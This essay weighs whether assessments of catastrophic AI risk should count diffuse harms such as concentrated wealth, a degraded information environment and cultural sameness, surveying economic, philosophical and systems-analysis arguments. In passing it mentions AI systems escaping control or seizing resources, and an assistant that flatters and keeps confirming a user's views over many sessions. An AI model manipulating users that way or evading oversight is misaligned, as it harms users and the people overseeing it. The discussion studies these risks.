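# Whether catastrophic AI risk should include diffuse social harms to information and inequality

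## What counts as a catastrophe, and which harms are in dispute

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause, or help cause, harm above some very high level of severity. Lawmakers and AI companies mostly apply the term to sudden events, such as a biological attack planned with an AI system's help, a large cyberattack, or an AI system escaping its operators' control. Some researchers want assessments of catastrophic risk to also include harms that build slowly and affect almost everyone a little, such as income and power concentrating in a few hands, a public that finds it harder to tell what is true, or a culture that loses variety and skill. Their opponents mostly accept that these harms are real but dispute whether they should be called "catastrophic".

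### Risk, catastrophe and existential catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates four uses of the word "risk": an unwanted event that may happen, the cause of such an event, the probability of the event, and that probability multiplied by the size of the consequences. The last of these is an expected cost, which lets an assessor compare different kinds of danger. In the paper's example, a chatbot gives wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations and the average liability claim is $500,000, so the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation.

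An unlikely disaster and a small, certain loss spread across many people can have the same expected cost. A 1-in-100 chance of a disaster costing $300 billion has an expected cost of $3 billion, and so does a certain loss of $10 for each of 300 million people. Most people would call only the disaster a catastrophe, and much of the dispute is about whether they have a good reason to.

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008), one of the founding collections on the subject, loosely defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could inflict "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". This definition sets no minimum death toll and does not require the damage to come from one event. The dangers the book covers include nuclear war and biological weapons, but also totalitarianism, which can last for decades. The definition therefore leaves room for harms that are not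 single events, although every danger in the book is far graver than a gradual loss of trust in the news.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population, today more than 800 million people, but still allows eventual recovery. Its examples include mass unemployment from automation, disinformation so persistent that democratic institutions fail, and the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's population. Whether diffuse harms meet this threshold depends on what "affects" means. If it includes making people slightly worse off, almost any widely used technology with a drawback would qualify, but if it covers only death or ruin, most diffuse harms would not.

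A grid by Bostrom, which Grey and Segerie reproduce, separates a harm's scope from its severity. Scope runs from a single person to all future generations. Severity for those affected runs from "imperceptible" through "endurable" to "crushing", which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. A global nuclear war is global and crushing. The disputed harms are also global, but they are endurable for most of the people affected, and some are barely noticeable.

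Existential risk is a narrower class than catastrophic risk. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Ord (2020) defines existential risks as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the obvious example, and in a 2019 talk Ord described two others: a world in ruins, where civilisation collapses and can never recover, and a world in chains, where a totalitarian regime controls the whole planet indefinitely. He excludes "new dark ages", which he thinks would be terrible, because humanity could recover from them. A pandemic that killed a quarter of the world's people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt.

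Ord adds a condition that Bostrom and Ćirković's wording lacks. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, he takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" and excludes "any combination of events that is bad in sum". On this reading, a century of gradual decline is not in itself an existential catastrophe, however much harm it does, unless at some moment it makes recovery impossible. Kasirzadeh rejects the restriction, arguing that many lesser harms can accumulate until a society collapses. Ord is defining a narrower class of catastrophe than Bostrom and Ćirković, however, so their definitions conflict a little less directly than they seem to. Someone could accept his single-event rule for existential catastrophes and still use a looser one for catastrophes from which humanity recovers.

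Requiring a catastrophe to be an event doesn't settle which losses count towards its size. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers the view that only losses intrinsic to the event should count. On this view, the deaths in the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami count because they are part of what people mean by "the tsunami". She finds the view relatively plausible for ordinary disasters but unworkable for existential ones, because most of what humanity would lose in a permanent dictatorship lies in the centuries after the takeover. She has doubts about the ordinary cases as well. COVID-19 killed people directly, but it also had educational, economic and cultural consequences that could play out over years, and Greaves thinks it at least arguably proper to include those when judging the pandemic's size as a catastrophe. If she is right, even an assessor who considers only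 sudden events has to count thinly spread losses. Anyone who limits catastrophes to events then needs a reason to count such losses when a pandemic causes them but not when a technology causes them without any single event.

### Acute harms, diffuse harms and externalities

An acute harm comes from an identifiable event, such as an explosion at a chemical plant. Investigators can say when and where it happened, who died, and usually what failed. A diffuse harm is spread over very many people and a long time. It is small for each person, and no single event causes it. Traffic fumes are an everyday example. Each car adds almost nothing to the pollution that millions of people breathe, and no doctor can trace a patient's asthma to a particular driver.

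Traffic fumes are also an externality, which is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it and that its price does not reflect. The driver pays for the fuel but not for the harm the fumes do to neighbours. Externalities and diffuse harms overlap but are not the same. If the exploding plant breaks windows across the street and its owner never pays for them, the damage is an externality, but it is acute rather than diffuse. A person who stops practising a skill because software now does the work bears much of the loss himself, so when millions do the same, the harm is diffuse but only partly an externality. An argument from externalities therefore applies more easily to some of the disputed harms than to others.

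The dispute centres on three harms. One is concentration of benefits, in which AI's gains in income, wealth or power go to a few people, firms or countries. Training the most capable models takes computing power, data, expertise and money that few organisations have. If such a model takes over the small online tasks that people do for pay on crowdwork platforms, customers pay less, the workers lose that income, and the model's owner receives what customers still spend.

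The information environment is the set of sources, channels and habits by which a society learns what is true, including people's trust in them. The AI incidents that Grey and Segerie mention include a deepfake, a realistic synthetic video, that showed the Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy surrendering. The video was a specific act by someone with a purpose. The diffuse harm is that it and thousands of other fakes may lead viewers to doubt genuine footage as well.

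Cultural degradation is the most contested of the three terms. It means a loss of variety, quality or human skill in what a society writes, makes and thinks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that uses Australian Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander art in its designs with no regard for what the symbols mean. It also describes a more general mechanism, in which models favour patterns that recur in their training data, so cultural products could grow more alike if enough people use the models' output. Critics can disagree about whether a change is degradation or a new style, so the charge can only be tested against something measurable, such as how similar essays are when their writers used the same model, or how well people perform a task after the tool is taken away.

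### Misuse, accident and structure

People who study AI risk have long sorted it by cause into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accident, where a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argues that these categories leave out a great deal because both consider only the last step before the harm. It proposes adding a third category, structure, which covers the ways a technology changes the incentives and surroundings in which everyone acts. Its historical example is the First World War. On one well-known but still debated account, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so helped bring on the war even though the trains ran exactly as intended.

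Structural pressures can also contribute to what looks like a simple accident. After an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

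Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest testing whether a risk is structural by imagining that one agent behaves differently. If a malicious user is stopped or an engineer is more careful, a risk of misuse or accident falls sharply, but a structural risk stays about the same. By this test the disputed harms are mostly structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list monopolistic markets and the displacement of workers among the harms that AI could do even if nothing malfunctions and nobody obviously misuses it, and both bear directly on the concentration of benefits. Cultural sameness is also structural, since each writer who accepts a model's suggestion may be making a sensible choice, and the loss appears only when millions of them do so. Harms to the information environment are of all three kinds. A faked surrender is misuse, a chatbot's false answer is an accident, and a general decline in trust is structural.

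However, "structural" describes what causes a harm, while "diffuse" describes how the harm is spread. In one of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples, AI makes it easier to find hidden missiles and submarines, and a state that fears losing them might strike first in a crisis. The resulting nuclear war would be an acute harm with a structural cause. Someone could therefore want catastrophe assessments to cover structural causes without wanting them to cover diffuse harms.

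### Recognised categories without a ranking

Catalogues of AI risk already include all of these harms. The AI Risk Repository, maintained by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, is a database of 1,725 risks that Slattery and colleagues extracted from 74 earlier frameworks and sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Distortion of the information environment falls under "pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality". Concentration of benefits falls under two subdomains, one for the centralisation of power and the unfair distribution of benefits, the other for rising inequality and worse jobs. Cultural degradation falls under "economic and cultural devaluation of human effort". The same table lists cyberattacks and weapons of mass harm. The domain that covers the economic and cultural harms appears in more than three quarters of the documents.

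An entry in the repository is evidence that people have described a risk, not that the harm has happened or how bad it would be. Slattery and colleagues say they could not capture how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact, which one would need to know to decide whether falling trust in news belongs in the same category as a bioweapon attack. They add that researchers have begun to estimate severity and likelihood for catastrophic AI risks, and that the field would benefit from the same work on other AI risks.

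The disagreement is therefore about how to rank and treat these harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, observe that people in AI safety often describe their goal as preventing catastrophes from future systems, and treat work on misinformation or the concentration of power as marginal. They point out that where a field draws its boundary affects its research priorities and which experts politicians hear from. They want AI safety to cover every harm from AI and to judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits. But they still write of "social" and "catastrophic" harms as separate groups, and one can accept their argument about AI safety without calling a social harm a catastrophe.

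### How a diffuse harm could enter a catastrophe assessment

A diffuse harm could belong in an assessment of catastrophic risk for any of three reasons, each requiring different evidence. First, the harm may be a catastrophe because of its total size. If several billion people are somewhat worse informed for decades, their bad decisions might together do more damage than a large disaster, but showing this requires a defensible way of adding up the losses. Second, the harm may cause a catastrophe later, as when two nuclear-armed governments misread each other in a crisis because neither can trust the footage it sees. In this case, the strength of the causal link matters much more than the size of the everyday loss. Third, the harm may weaken the response to a catastrophe that has another cause. A population that no longer believes its health authorities will fare worse in a pandemic, and an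 assessor needs to estimate how many more people would die than if trust were intact.

People who agree on all these definitions still divide into four camps. Some hold that costs spread across a whole society can amount to a catastrophe even if no disaster follows. Others, including Kasirzadeh, hold that small harms can build on one another and weaken a society until a shock brings it down. The third camp defends the narrow definition and wants to limit catastrophic risk to severe, identifiable events, so that the rules against them stay precise enough to apply. The fourth considers the diffuse harms important but wants other laws and institutions to deal with them under a different name.

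## The case that spread-out costs can themselves be a catastrophe

The first of the four camps would call a harm a catastrophe based on its total alone. This view relies on an economic claim, that AI imposes large costs nobody pays for, and a moral claim, that enough small losses are together as grave as many deaths. Writers in this camp mostly argue for the economic claim and assume the moral one.

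### Centralised benefits, distributed costs

*AI as a Civilizational Risk Part 1/6* (Kamyshev, 2022) appeared on the forum LessWrong a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It opens a series about the AI of its day, which included the ranking systems that choose what people see on social media and the first usable text generators. Kamyshev, who had worked for both search engines and social media companies, argues that the largest technology firms make their money by changing people's behaviour, either to keep them on a site or to get them to buy something. A few companies take the profit while everyone else bears the harm in lost time, worse mental health and distrust, which no price reflects. Kamyshev compares this to pollution and calls it an "anti-economy", since GDP includes the companies' revenue but not what everyone else loses.

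This pollution damages signals. A product review is useful because it usually means somebody bought the product, and a thoughtful letter is useful because it usually means somebody took the trouble to write it. Once a program can produce either with almost no effort, readers can't infer much from them, so they get fooled or start to demand proof that takes more effort to produce. Kamyshev expects social cohesion to fall over time. In the series, cohesion means roughly how far people act as though other people's welfare were part of their own concerns. Kamyshev concedes that the idea has no formal definition, and offers no way to measure it.

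Spam is a clear example. A sender pays almost nothing to reach millions of people and needs only a handful of responses to make a profit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten million people each spend five seconds deleting a message that earns its sender $5,000. Together they lose nearly 14,000 hours, worth about $280,000 at $20 an hour, though each person loses less than three cents.

Kamyshev focuses more on what happens next, when people stop answering calls from unknown numbers. The telephone then becomes less useful to honest callers too, which can lead to deaths, for example if a patient ignores a hospital's call. Legitimate businesses then adopt similar methods, such as buying fake reviews. Good products no longer stand out, so honest makers earn less from quality. Real output may then fall, even though each fake review did hardly any harm. Text generators make each of these steps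 cheaper.

In *AI as a Civilizational Risk Part 2/6*, Kamyshev blames many actors besides spammers. The first are social media companies, which rank posts by how well they hold people's attention and so favour the quarrels that split a country. On a search engine, by contrast, a search counts as successful when the user quickly clicks a link and doesn't come back. Kamyshev also blames advertisers, news organisations that chase clicks, and governments, which Kamyshev expects to flood online debate with bots to discourage dissent or stir up hatred of an enemy. Much of the part about governments is conjecture, and Kamyshev admits that reliable information on covert operations is hard to collect. AI developers appear mainly as suppliers whom governments can pressure.

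### Testing the series by its own measure

Unusually for this literature, Kamyshev named some dates and a measure, life expectancy, which is harder to inflate with worthless activity than GDP is. US life expectancy fell from 78.8 years in 2014 to 76.1 in 2021. Kamyshev attributed most, but not all, of the extra deaths of the pandemic years to COVID-19, and wrote that the trend over the next couple of years would be an important sign of whether social damage was outpacing technical progress. The series predicts that "deaths of despair" from causes such as suicide and drugs will keep rising, and says it is quite possible that life expectancy will not grow again for decades.

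US life expectancy recovered within two years. The CDC's *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline* (2026) gives 78.4 years for 2023 and 79 for 2024, the highest figure in the country's history. The overdose death rate fell by 26.2% between those two years, the steepest drop on record. Tsai's *Provisional Data* (2026) reports that the overall death rate fell by another 4.6% in 2025, to a record low, with declines in every age group.

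Kamyshev puts the chance of hyperinflation by 2033 at 31%, of civil war at about 5%, and of life expectancy dropping to 65 at about 3%. The meaning of the 31% changes within the series. In the opening essay it is the chance that the United States or much of the West collapses in any form if nobody makes narrow AI safe. Later it is the unconditional chance of hyperinflation alone. For 2070, Kamyshev puts the chance of collapse at 92% if the safety work never happens.

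Economists usually reserve "hyperinflation" for price rises of around 50% a month, and in Kamyshev's example, revolutionary France, the worst month reached 143%. US consumer prices rose 22.0% over five years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026*, or about 4.1% a year. EconoTimes' *US consumer prices rise 0.4% in October from prior month* (2026) gives an annual rate of 3.7% for September 2026. These rates are well above the Federal Reserve's 2% target but nowhere near a currency collapse.

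Life expectancy, the indicator Kamyshev chose, has recovered during the years in which hundreds of millions of people took up chatbots, which counts against the argument. The recovery doesn't refute a forecast for 2033 or show that the harms are imaginary, and an event with a 31% chance usually doesn't happen anyway. CBS News attributes the recovery in the 2024 figures to the fading of the pandemic and to fewer deaths from heart disease, cancer and overdoses, and changes of that size would hide a modest effect of AI in either direction. Kamyshev also writes that life expectancy is failing to rise as much as it could. That may be true, but no observed figure could count against that version of the argument.

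Life expectancy is also a poor measure of most of the disputed harms, since people can live longer while knowing less and writing worse. And the forecasts are about collapse, which is more than this camp needs to show. It needs to show only Kamyshev's other claim, that companies whose business is persuasion may already be a net loss to humanity. The series offers an analogy with pollution for this claim, but no estimate.

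### More careful economic versions

Daron Acemoglu, an economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, made a more careful case in *Harms of AI* (2021). He uses small formal models to show how AI could leave a society worse off even if every firm and user makes a sensible choice, though he does not forecast a collapse.

In one model of data sharing, a platform that tracks one person also learns a good deal about others with similar tastes. Withholding their own data then protects less of their privacy, so they accept a lower price for it. As a result, people share more data than they would if they decided as a group.

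Another harm Acemoglu describes comes from automation. Suppose a firm pays a worker $25 an hour, her next-best job would produce only $18 worth of output, and a machine can do her work for $22. The firm saves $3 an hour by buying the machine, but society spends $22 of resources to free labour worth $18, and so loses $4. These figures are only an illustration, but Acemoglu's result depends on this gap between a worker's wage and the value of what she would produce in her next-best job. He also discusses damage to political debate. He says there is no conclusive evidence that any of these harms is imminent or substantial, and that they come from how companies and governments currently choose to develop and use AI, not from the technology itself. He would consider regulation early because some of the harms may be hard to reverse once AI is everywhere.

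Acemoglu has since worked with Kong and Ozdaglar on a model of "knowledge collapse", which *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) summarises and criticises. In the model, a person who works out her own problem also adds a little to what everybody knows, for instance by correcting a colleague or posting a solution. An AI agent can give her the answer without adding anything to this shared knowledge. If people cut back their own effort sharply enough, shared knowledge shrinks until the society settles at a low level of it. Over some range, a more accurate AI then leaves people worse off. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* objects that nobody has measured how sharply people do cut back, although the result depends on it, and that the model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge itself. The second objection is more damaging, because an AI system that added sound results to shared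 knowledge would weaken or reverse the decline. The critique also points to a long history of similar alarms about earlier technologies.

*Cognitive Debt* (2026) describes a related loss. A population that can check what AI systems produce is a public good, because everyone benefits when somebody catches a mistake. A person who lets AI do her thinking considers what her own skill will be worth to her later, but not what it is worth to the people whose errors she would have caught. That value to others is the externality on each bit of practice she skips. Competition makes the problem worse, because everyone might prefer that people relied less on AI, yet anyone who cuts back alone falls behind colleagues who don't.

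The same process can concentrate benefits and damage information. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, start from the old problem that information costs almost nothing to copy, so its price in a competitive market falls towards zero. Journalists and researchers have survived because copyright, public funding, secrecy and the difficulty of extracting insight from documents kept the price up. AI removes much of that difficulty. The owners of the systems that gather and process information can then keep most of its value, while the people who produce it lose their reason to continue. Vincent and colleagues warn that, at the extreme, this could end in a "capital singularity", with financial and informational power held by very few actors or only one.

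An outcome like that would be a catastrophe on most definitions, and it involves no attack or malfunction. Butterick's central argument in *Extinction-level capitalism* is that AI working exactly as intended would gradually corrode liberal democracy, perhaps irreversibly, even if it made most people materially better off in the near term. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) considers a similar outcome but treats it as a tail risk, an unlikely extreme, and allows that AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. They differ mainly over how likely the outcome is, which a model of externalities can't settle. Such a model can show that a price is wrong and in which direction, but someone still has to measure by how much.

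### Harm that no single output reveals

A harm of this kind could be large and still escape notice. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that people underestimate harms that depend on a history of use, because safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They call this the trajectory neglect thesis. In their example, a user keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, so a reviewer could approve them all and miss a harm that builds up over many sessions. The assistant may learn which explanations the user accepts and keep confirming them, until the user finds it hard to consider any other.

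Li and colleagues give three reasons why such harm is less visible. The first is salience and observability. A tester can copy a dangerous answer and inspect it, but a slow loss of confidence in one's own judgement leaves no such record and is much less dramatic than an engineered plague. The second is attribution. If someone grows more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be causing the isolation, the isolation may be driving the use, or both. The third is measurement, because researchers have to choose an outcome, a baseline and a period, and an average can hide severe harm to a small group.

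They acknowledge that the direct evidence they cite is thin. In one four-week experiment, researchers assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation and found no significant difference in how they fared. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but the researchers had not randomised the amount of use, so the extra use may have been a result of doing worse rather than the cause. A three-week study found that repeated use of a sycophantic AI, one that agrees too readily, affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real-world social interactions.

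They say that a risk should not get low priority just because it is hard to see, and that a clean record on sampled outputs does not show a system to be safe for years of daily use. They don't say that accumulative risks are as severe as existential ones, that repeated use of AI is harmful in general, or that chatbots will have the same effects as social media. They also note that some people feel less lonely after using AI companions, and that good advice is supposed to change what people believe and do. Their points about visibility and sampled outputs seem right and remove one excuse for leaving diffuse harms out of an assessment, but a harm that is hard to see may also be small.

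### Whether small losses add up

Even if somebody measured such a harm and found that it left each of a billion people slightly worse off, calling the total a catastrophe would assume that losses to different people add up. Moral philosophers have disagreed about that for decades.

Derek Parfit's case of the harmless torturers, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is the usual starting point. A thousand torturers have a thousand victims, each wired to a machine. Originally, each torturer turned the dial on one victim's machine a thousand times, and the victim ended in agony. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the dial once on every machine. Every victim suffers as before, but no torturer has made any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concludes that the torturers still act wrongly because of what they do together.

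Parfit's case of the torturers fits some of AI's harms well. Someone who receives hundreds of scam calls, each from a different caller, may stop using the telephone altogether, though no single call made much difference. But in Parfit's case the small contributions all fall on the same victims and leave each of them in agony. Most of the disputed harms leave nobody in agony, and their total becomes large only when an assessor adds up mild losses across a great many people. So the case shows that adding only a little doesn't excuse a contributor, but it doesn't show that a billion mild losses are as bad as one terrible one.

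Alastair Norcross defends that further step in "Comparing Harms: Headaches and Human Lives" (1997). He argues that one death is less bad than a great many people each suffering an injury slightly less bad than death. That outcome is in turn less bad than enough people suffering a slightly milder injury, and so on down to a headache. If "worse than" is transitive, some number of headaches is worse than a death. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say which comparison fails or deny that "worse than" is transitive. Norcross adds that people already accept trades of this kind. A much lower speed limit would save many lives every year, but hardly anyone thinks society must impose one, because so many drivers would lose a little time.

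T. M. Scanlon's best-known example counts against this view. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he describes Jones, a technician trapped under equipment in a television station during a World Cup match and suffering painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks they must free him at once, however many millions are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as Jones's, and the viewers' smaller complaints don't add up to one.

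Few philosophers want to stop adding up harms across people entirely, since it seems clear that one should save many people from a grave injury before saving one person from a slightly graver one. In "How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?" (2014), Alex Voorhoeve proposes a form of limited aggregation, in which lesser claims count against a greater one only if they are strong enough to be relevant to it. His test is whether a person facing the lesser harm could permissibly save herself from it rather than save a stranger from the greater one. Someone about to become permanently bedridden might be entitled to put herself before a stranger who would otherwise die, so enough such people can outweigh one death. But no number of headaches can outweigh a death, because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

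Under Voorhoeve's rule, only some of the disputed harms can be weighed against deaths. A worker who loses her livelihood for good has a serious claim, and millions of such workers might weigh against many deaths. Blander novels are too small a loss to compete with a death, even if a billion readers suffer it. The rule depends on how severe each person's loss is, not on how suddenly it happens. The World Health Organization attributes about seven million early deaths a year to air pollution, and a limited aggregator can count every one, even though no single event caused them. So this camp's case is easiest to defend where a thinly spread cause does grave damage to some people, and much harder to defend where everyone's loss is mild.

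Limited aggregation is hard to apply to risks, and preventing catastrophes means reducing risks. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack that would kill one person in 1,000, each person has a one-in-a-million chance of dying in it, which is a risk that people accept for minor conveniences. If claims are weighed by what each person stands to lose in advance, the case for preventing the attack also depends on adding up many small claims. Defenders of limited aggregation can reply that some people would in fact die and that their claims are the ones to weigh, but they disagree among themselves about this. Scanlon's verdict on Jones therefore doesn't directly imply that sudden disasters outrank diffuse harms.

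### Every technology has side effects

Sceptics reply that none of this is special to AI. Cars, television and chemical fertiliser all harm outsiders, and few people describe the total harm as a catastrophe. They add that if AI endangers everyone, its developers are in danger too and have their own reasons to be careful. In their view, the real problem is that nobody can predict what a technology will do once billions of people use it for decades. A known externality calls for a tax or something like it, whereas unpredictable effects call for research and monitoring. Kamyshev leans towards the first approach in *AI as a Civilizational Risk Part 6/6*, which urges people to understand the pricing of externalities and suggests a right not to be "nudged" too hard. Li and colleagues, who want long-term studies of users, lean towards the second.

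A difference of degree is enough for this camp, because its claim is about total harm, and a technology that enters almost every kind of work could do a great deal of harm in total. Damage to the information environment may also be different in kind from other side effects. People dealt with smog because they could see it, scientists could trace it, and voters believed enough of what they heard to demand a law. A technology that weakens those abilities also weakens the usual way of correcting its own side effects. That is a reason to worry about this harm more than most, though it depends on how much damage AI is actually doing to the information environment, which has to be measured.

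The harder problem is that anyone who adds up five-second losses across a billion people must also add up five-second gains, and a chatbot that saves each user a few minutes a day produces an enormous total. This is less of a problem for assessors of acute risk. Nobody subtracts the value of electricity from the death toll of a nuclear accident, because people could have had the electricity without the accident. Some diffuse harms can also be separated from the benefits. People can have e-mail without spam, and an assistant can be useful without flattering anyone. But when students lose a skill because a tool does the work for them, the loss and the convenience come from the same act, so an assessment that reports only the loss is incomplete.

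## The case that small harms build up to a collapse

People who hold the second position judge a diffuse harm by how it affects the chance or death toll of a later disaster, so they don't have to add up a billion small losses. But they do have to establish cause and effect. If the harm is distrust of doctors, they have to show that AI caused the distrust, that it would lead to deaths in a pandemic, and roughly how many.

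### Present AI as a risk factor

Ord uses the term "risk factor" for something that may not be an existential catastrophe itself but makes one more likely or harder to respond to. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity would probably survive it, but it would give governments reasons to use nuclear weapons or build worse ones. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) applied the idea to existing AI systems, while much of the literature was about hypothetical systems at least as capable as people.

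Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace how AI's effects on information and on power between states, companies and citizens could contribute to the dangers that Ord lists. An AI race could raise tension between nuclear states and, if it turned military, make a first strike more likely. Quarantines and vaccines work in a pandemic only if enough people cooperate, so falsehoods that spread on social media could lead to deaths. Companies or governments racing each other may neglect safety, and may still be doing so when they build much more dangerous systems. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen expect AI to add little to the risk from asteroids or supervolcanoes, except through general effects. For instance, a polarised legislature struggles to pass laws about anything, and a government preoccupied with a rivalry has less attention for other threats.

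The result is a diagram with arrows from present-day AI to nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and other dangers. Each arrow is believable, but the diagram doesn't show how strong the effects are, and some may be too weak to matter. People refused vaccines long before recommendation algorithms existed, so AI could account for only part of the refusal in the next pandemic. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also mostly leave out AI's benefits, though they grant that it could help a great deal against the same dangers.

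This form of the second position requires the least change from an assessor, who can keep the usual list of catastrophes and adjust how likely or how deadly each one is. The other models require more change because in them the diffuse harms cause most of the damage.

### The accumulative hypothesis

Kasirzadeh contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources to pursue a badly chosen goal. In the accumulative hypothesis, many less severe disruptions gradually weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

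She explains the second path with systems analysis, the study of how connected parts produce behaviour that no part would produce alone. The path begins with a disturbance, which may be as minor as a software bug in one AI model. The disturbance spreads through connected systems, as the failure of one power station can overload others. It then grows, either because other systems build on a faulty output or because its effects feed back on their cause. In one of her examples, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with still more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. The last stage is a tipping point, where a small extra disturbance changes the state of the whole system.

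Unlike the decisive path, where one system reaches almost everything and no resistance is strong enough to stop it, the accumulative path involves many AI systems that each disturb their own part of society. The damage compounds where those parts meet. Kasirzadeh draws this path as a zigzag because she expects society to recover partially along the way while growing more fragile overall.

She illustrates this with a "perfect storm" scenario set in 2040. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The United States and China lead rival blocs with separate technologies and financial systems. Fake content has made reasonable public debate nearly impossible, people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching, and criminals break into networks through household devices. Then an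 AI-driven cyberattack brings down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, while AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail. Governments are too busy with problems at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The trigger in this scenario, blackouts across three continents, would be a catastrophe on almost any definition and would kill people even in a healthy society. The scenario therefore illustrates how diffuse harms could make a terrible event worse. It gives much less support to Kasirzadeh's stronger claim that a modest disturbance could start the collapse in a sufficiently fragile world.

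The trigger also brings her closer to Ord than she suggests. Her collapse happens on a particular date, and Ord could call that the decisive moment, even though its causes had built up for decades. A rule that counts only events would therefore include her catastrophe. But an investigator using that rule would get the causes wrong if they blamed everything on the cyberattack and ignored what had made the world so fragile.

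Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before, yet humanity survived and recovered. She answers that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier civilisation, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption now spreads fast, but not that it is permanent, since trade and travel resumed. Connected regions can also send each other help, though none could do so if they all collapsed at once.

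The objection has less force against a weaker reading that Kasirzadeh mentions, accumulative catastrophic risk, because it doesn't require a permanent collapse. Past collapses even support this reading, since they show that societies can break down badly without any overwhelming shock.

Kasirzadeh also discusses the complaint that her model is too complex to predict anything. In her view the complexity is an advantage, because it reflects how AI affects the world and shows what to monitor. This only partly answers the complaint, since a model can be realistic and still give no usable forecast. A better defence is that some useful assessments don't need forecasts. Bank regulators can't say when the next crash will come, but they can assume a severe one and calculate which banks would fail. Doing the same for a society would require knowing how strongly its parts affect one another and where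 its breaking points are. She leaves estimating those breaking points to other work.

### Bales's polycrisis

A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales (2025) applies this idea to AI risk in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. He uses "catastrophe" to mean an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense. He explicitly assumes that AI becomes much more capable and enters the economy, the military and research. He also assumes that no single actor dominates the world at the outset, that change is slow enough for people to keep up, at least with the help of AI tools, and that no AI agent has a limitless goal that would lead it to conquer the world for resources. These assumptions remove the usual conditions for a sudden takeover, so that he can ask whether a catastrophe could still happen.

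His argument has three claims. The first, which he labels HARMS, is that AI will cause several kinds of harm. He lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, the spread of biological weapons, accidents, lower wages or unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. The claim requires enough of these to happen, but not all. The list includes both acute and diffuse harms, so his model describes how the two combine.

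The second claim, INTERACTION, is that the harms together do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. Some pairs interact directly. For example, a cyberattack on a laboratory could release the knowledge needed to make a weapon. Bales puts more weight on a general mechanism, in which one harm leaves society less able to deal with the others, and he describes four ways this could happen.

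- Inequality may break the social contract. As the gap widens, more people compete for a place in the elite, and those who fail may turn against it with the support of a resentful public. The resulting unrest weakens the state. Bales takes this account from work by Turchin and by Acemoglu and Johnson, and it depends on evidence that inequality really does breed instability.
- Repeated harms may exhaust a society. At the peaks of COVID-19 the British health service had little capacity left for anything else, and people who live through one disaster after another can become defeatist.
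- Rich people may not feel the harm. Someone who can pay for a private hospital suffers less when an accident closes the public one, and so has less reason to use their influence to fix the problem.
- Disinformation may leave people unable to agree on what is wrong, at a time when rapid change already makes it hard to stay informed.

Two harms can be worse together than the sum of their separate effects, depending on how a society's defences combine. Suppose a country has two defences against an epidemic. Its people may follow health advice, or its hospitals may cope with the sick. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that each defence works 90% of the time, independently of the other. Disinformation cuts the first to 50%, and cyberattacks on hospitals do the same to the second.

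| Harms present | Chance of coping if either defence is enough | Chance of coping if both are needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 99% | 81% |
| Disinformation only | 95% | 45% |
| Cyberattacks only | 95% | 45% |
| Both | 75% | 25% |

If either defence is enough on its own, the country fails to cope only when both defences fail. Each harm alone then lowers the chance of coping by four percentage points, but together they lower it by 24. An assessor who studied each harm separately, assuming everything else was in order, would count only eight points and miss two thirds of the combined drop.

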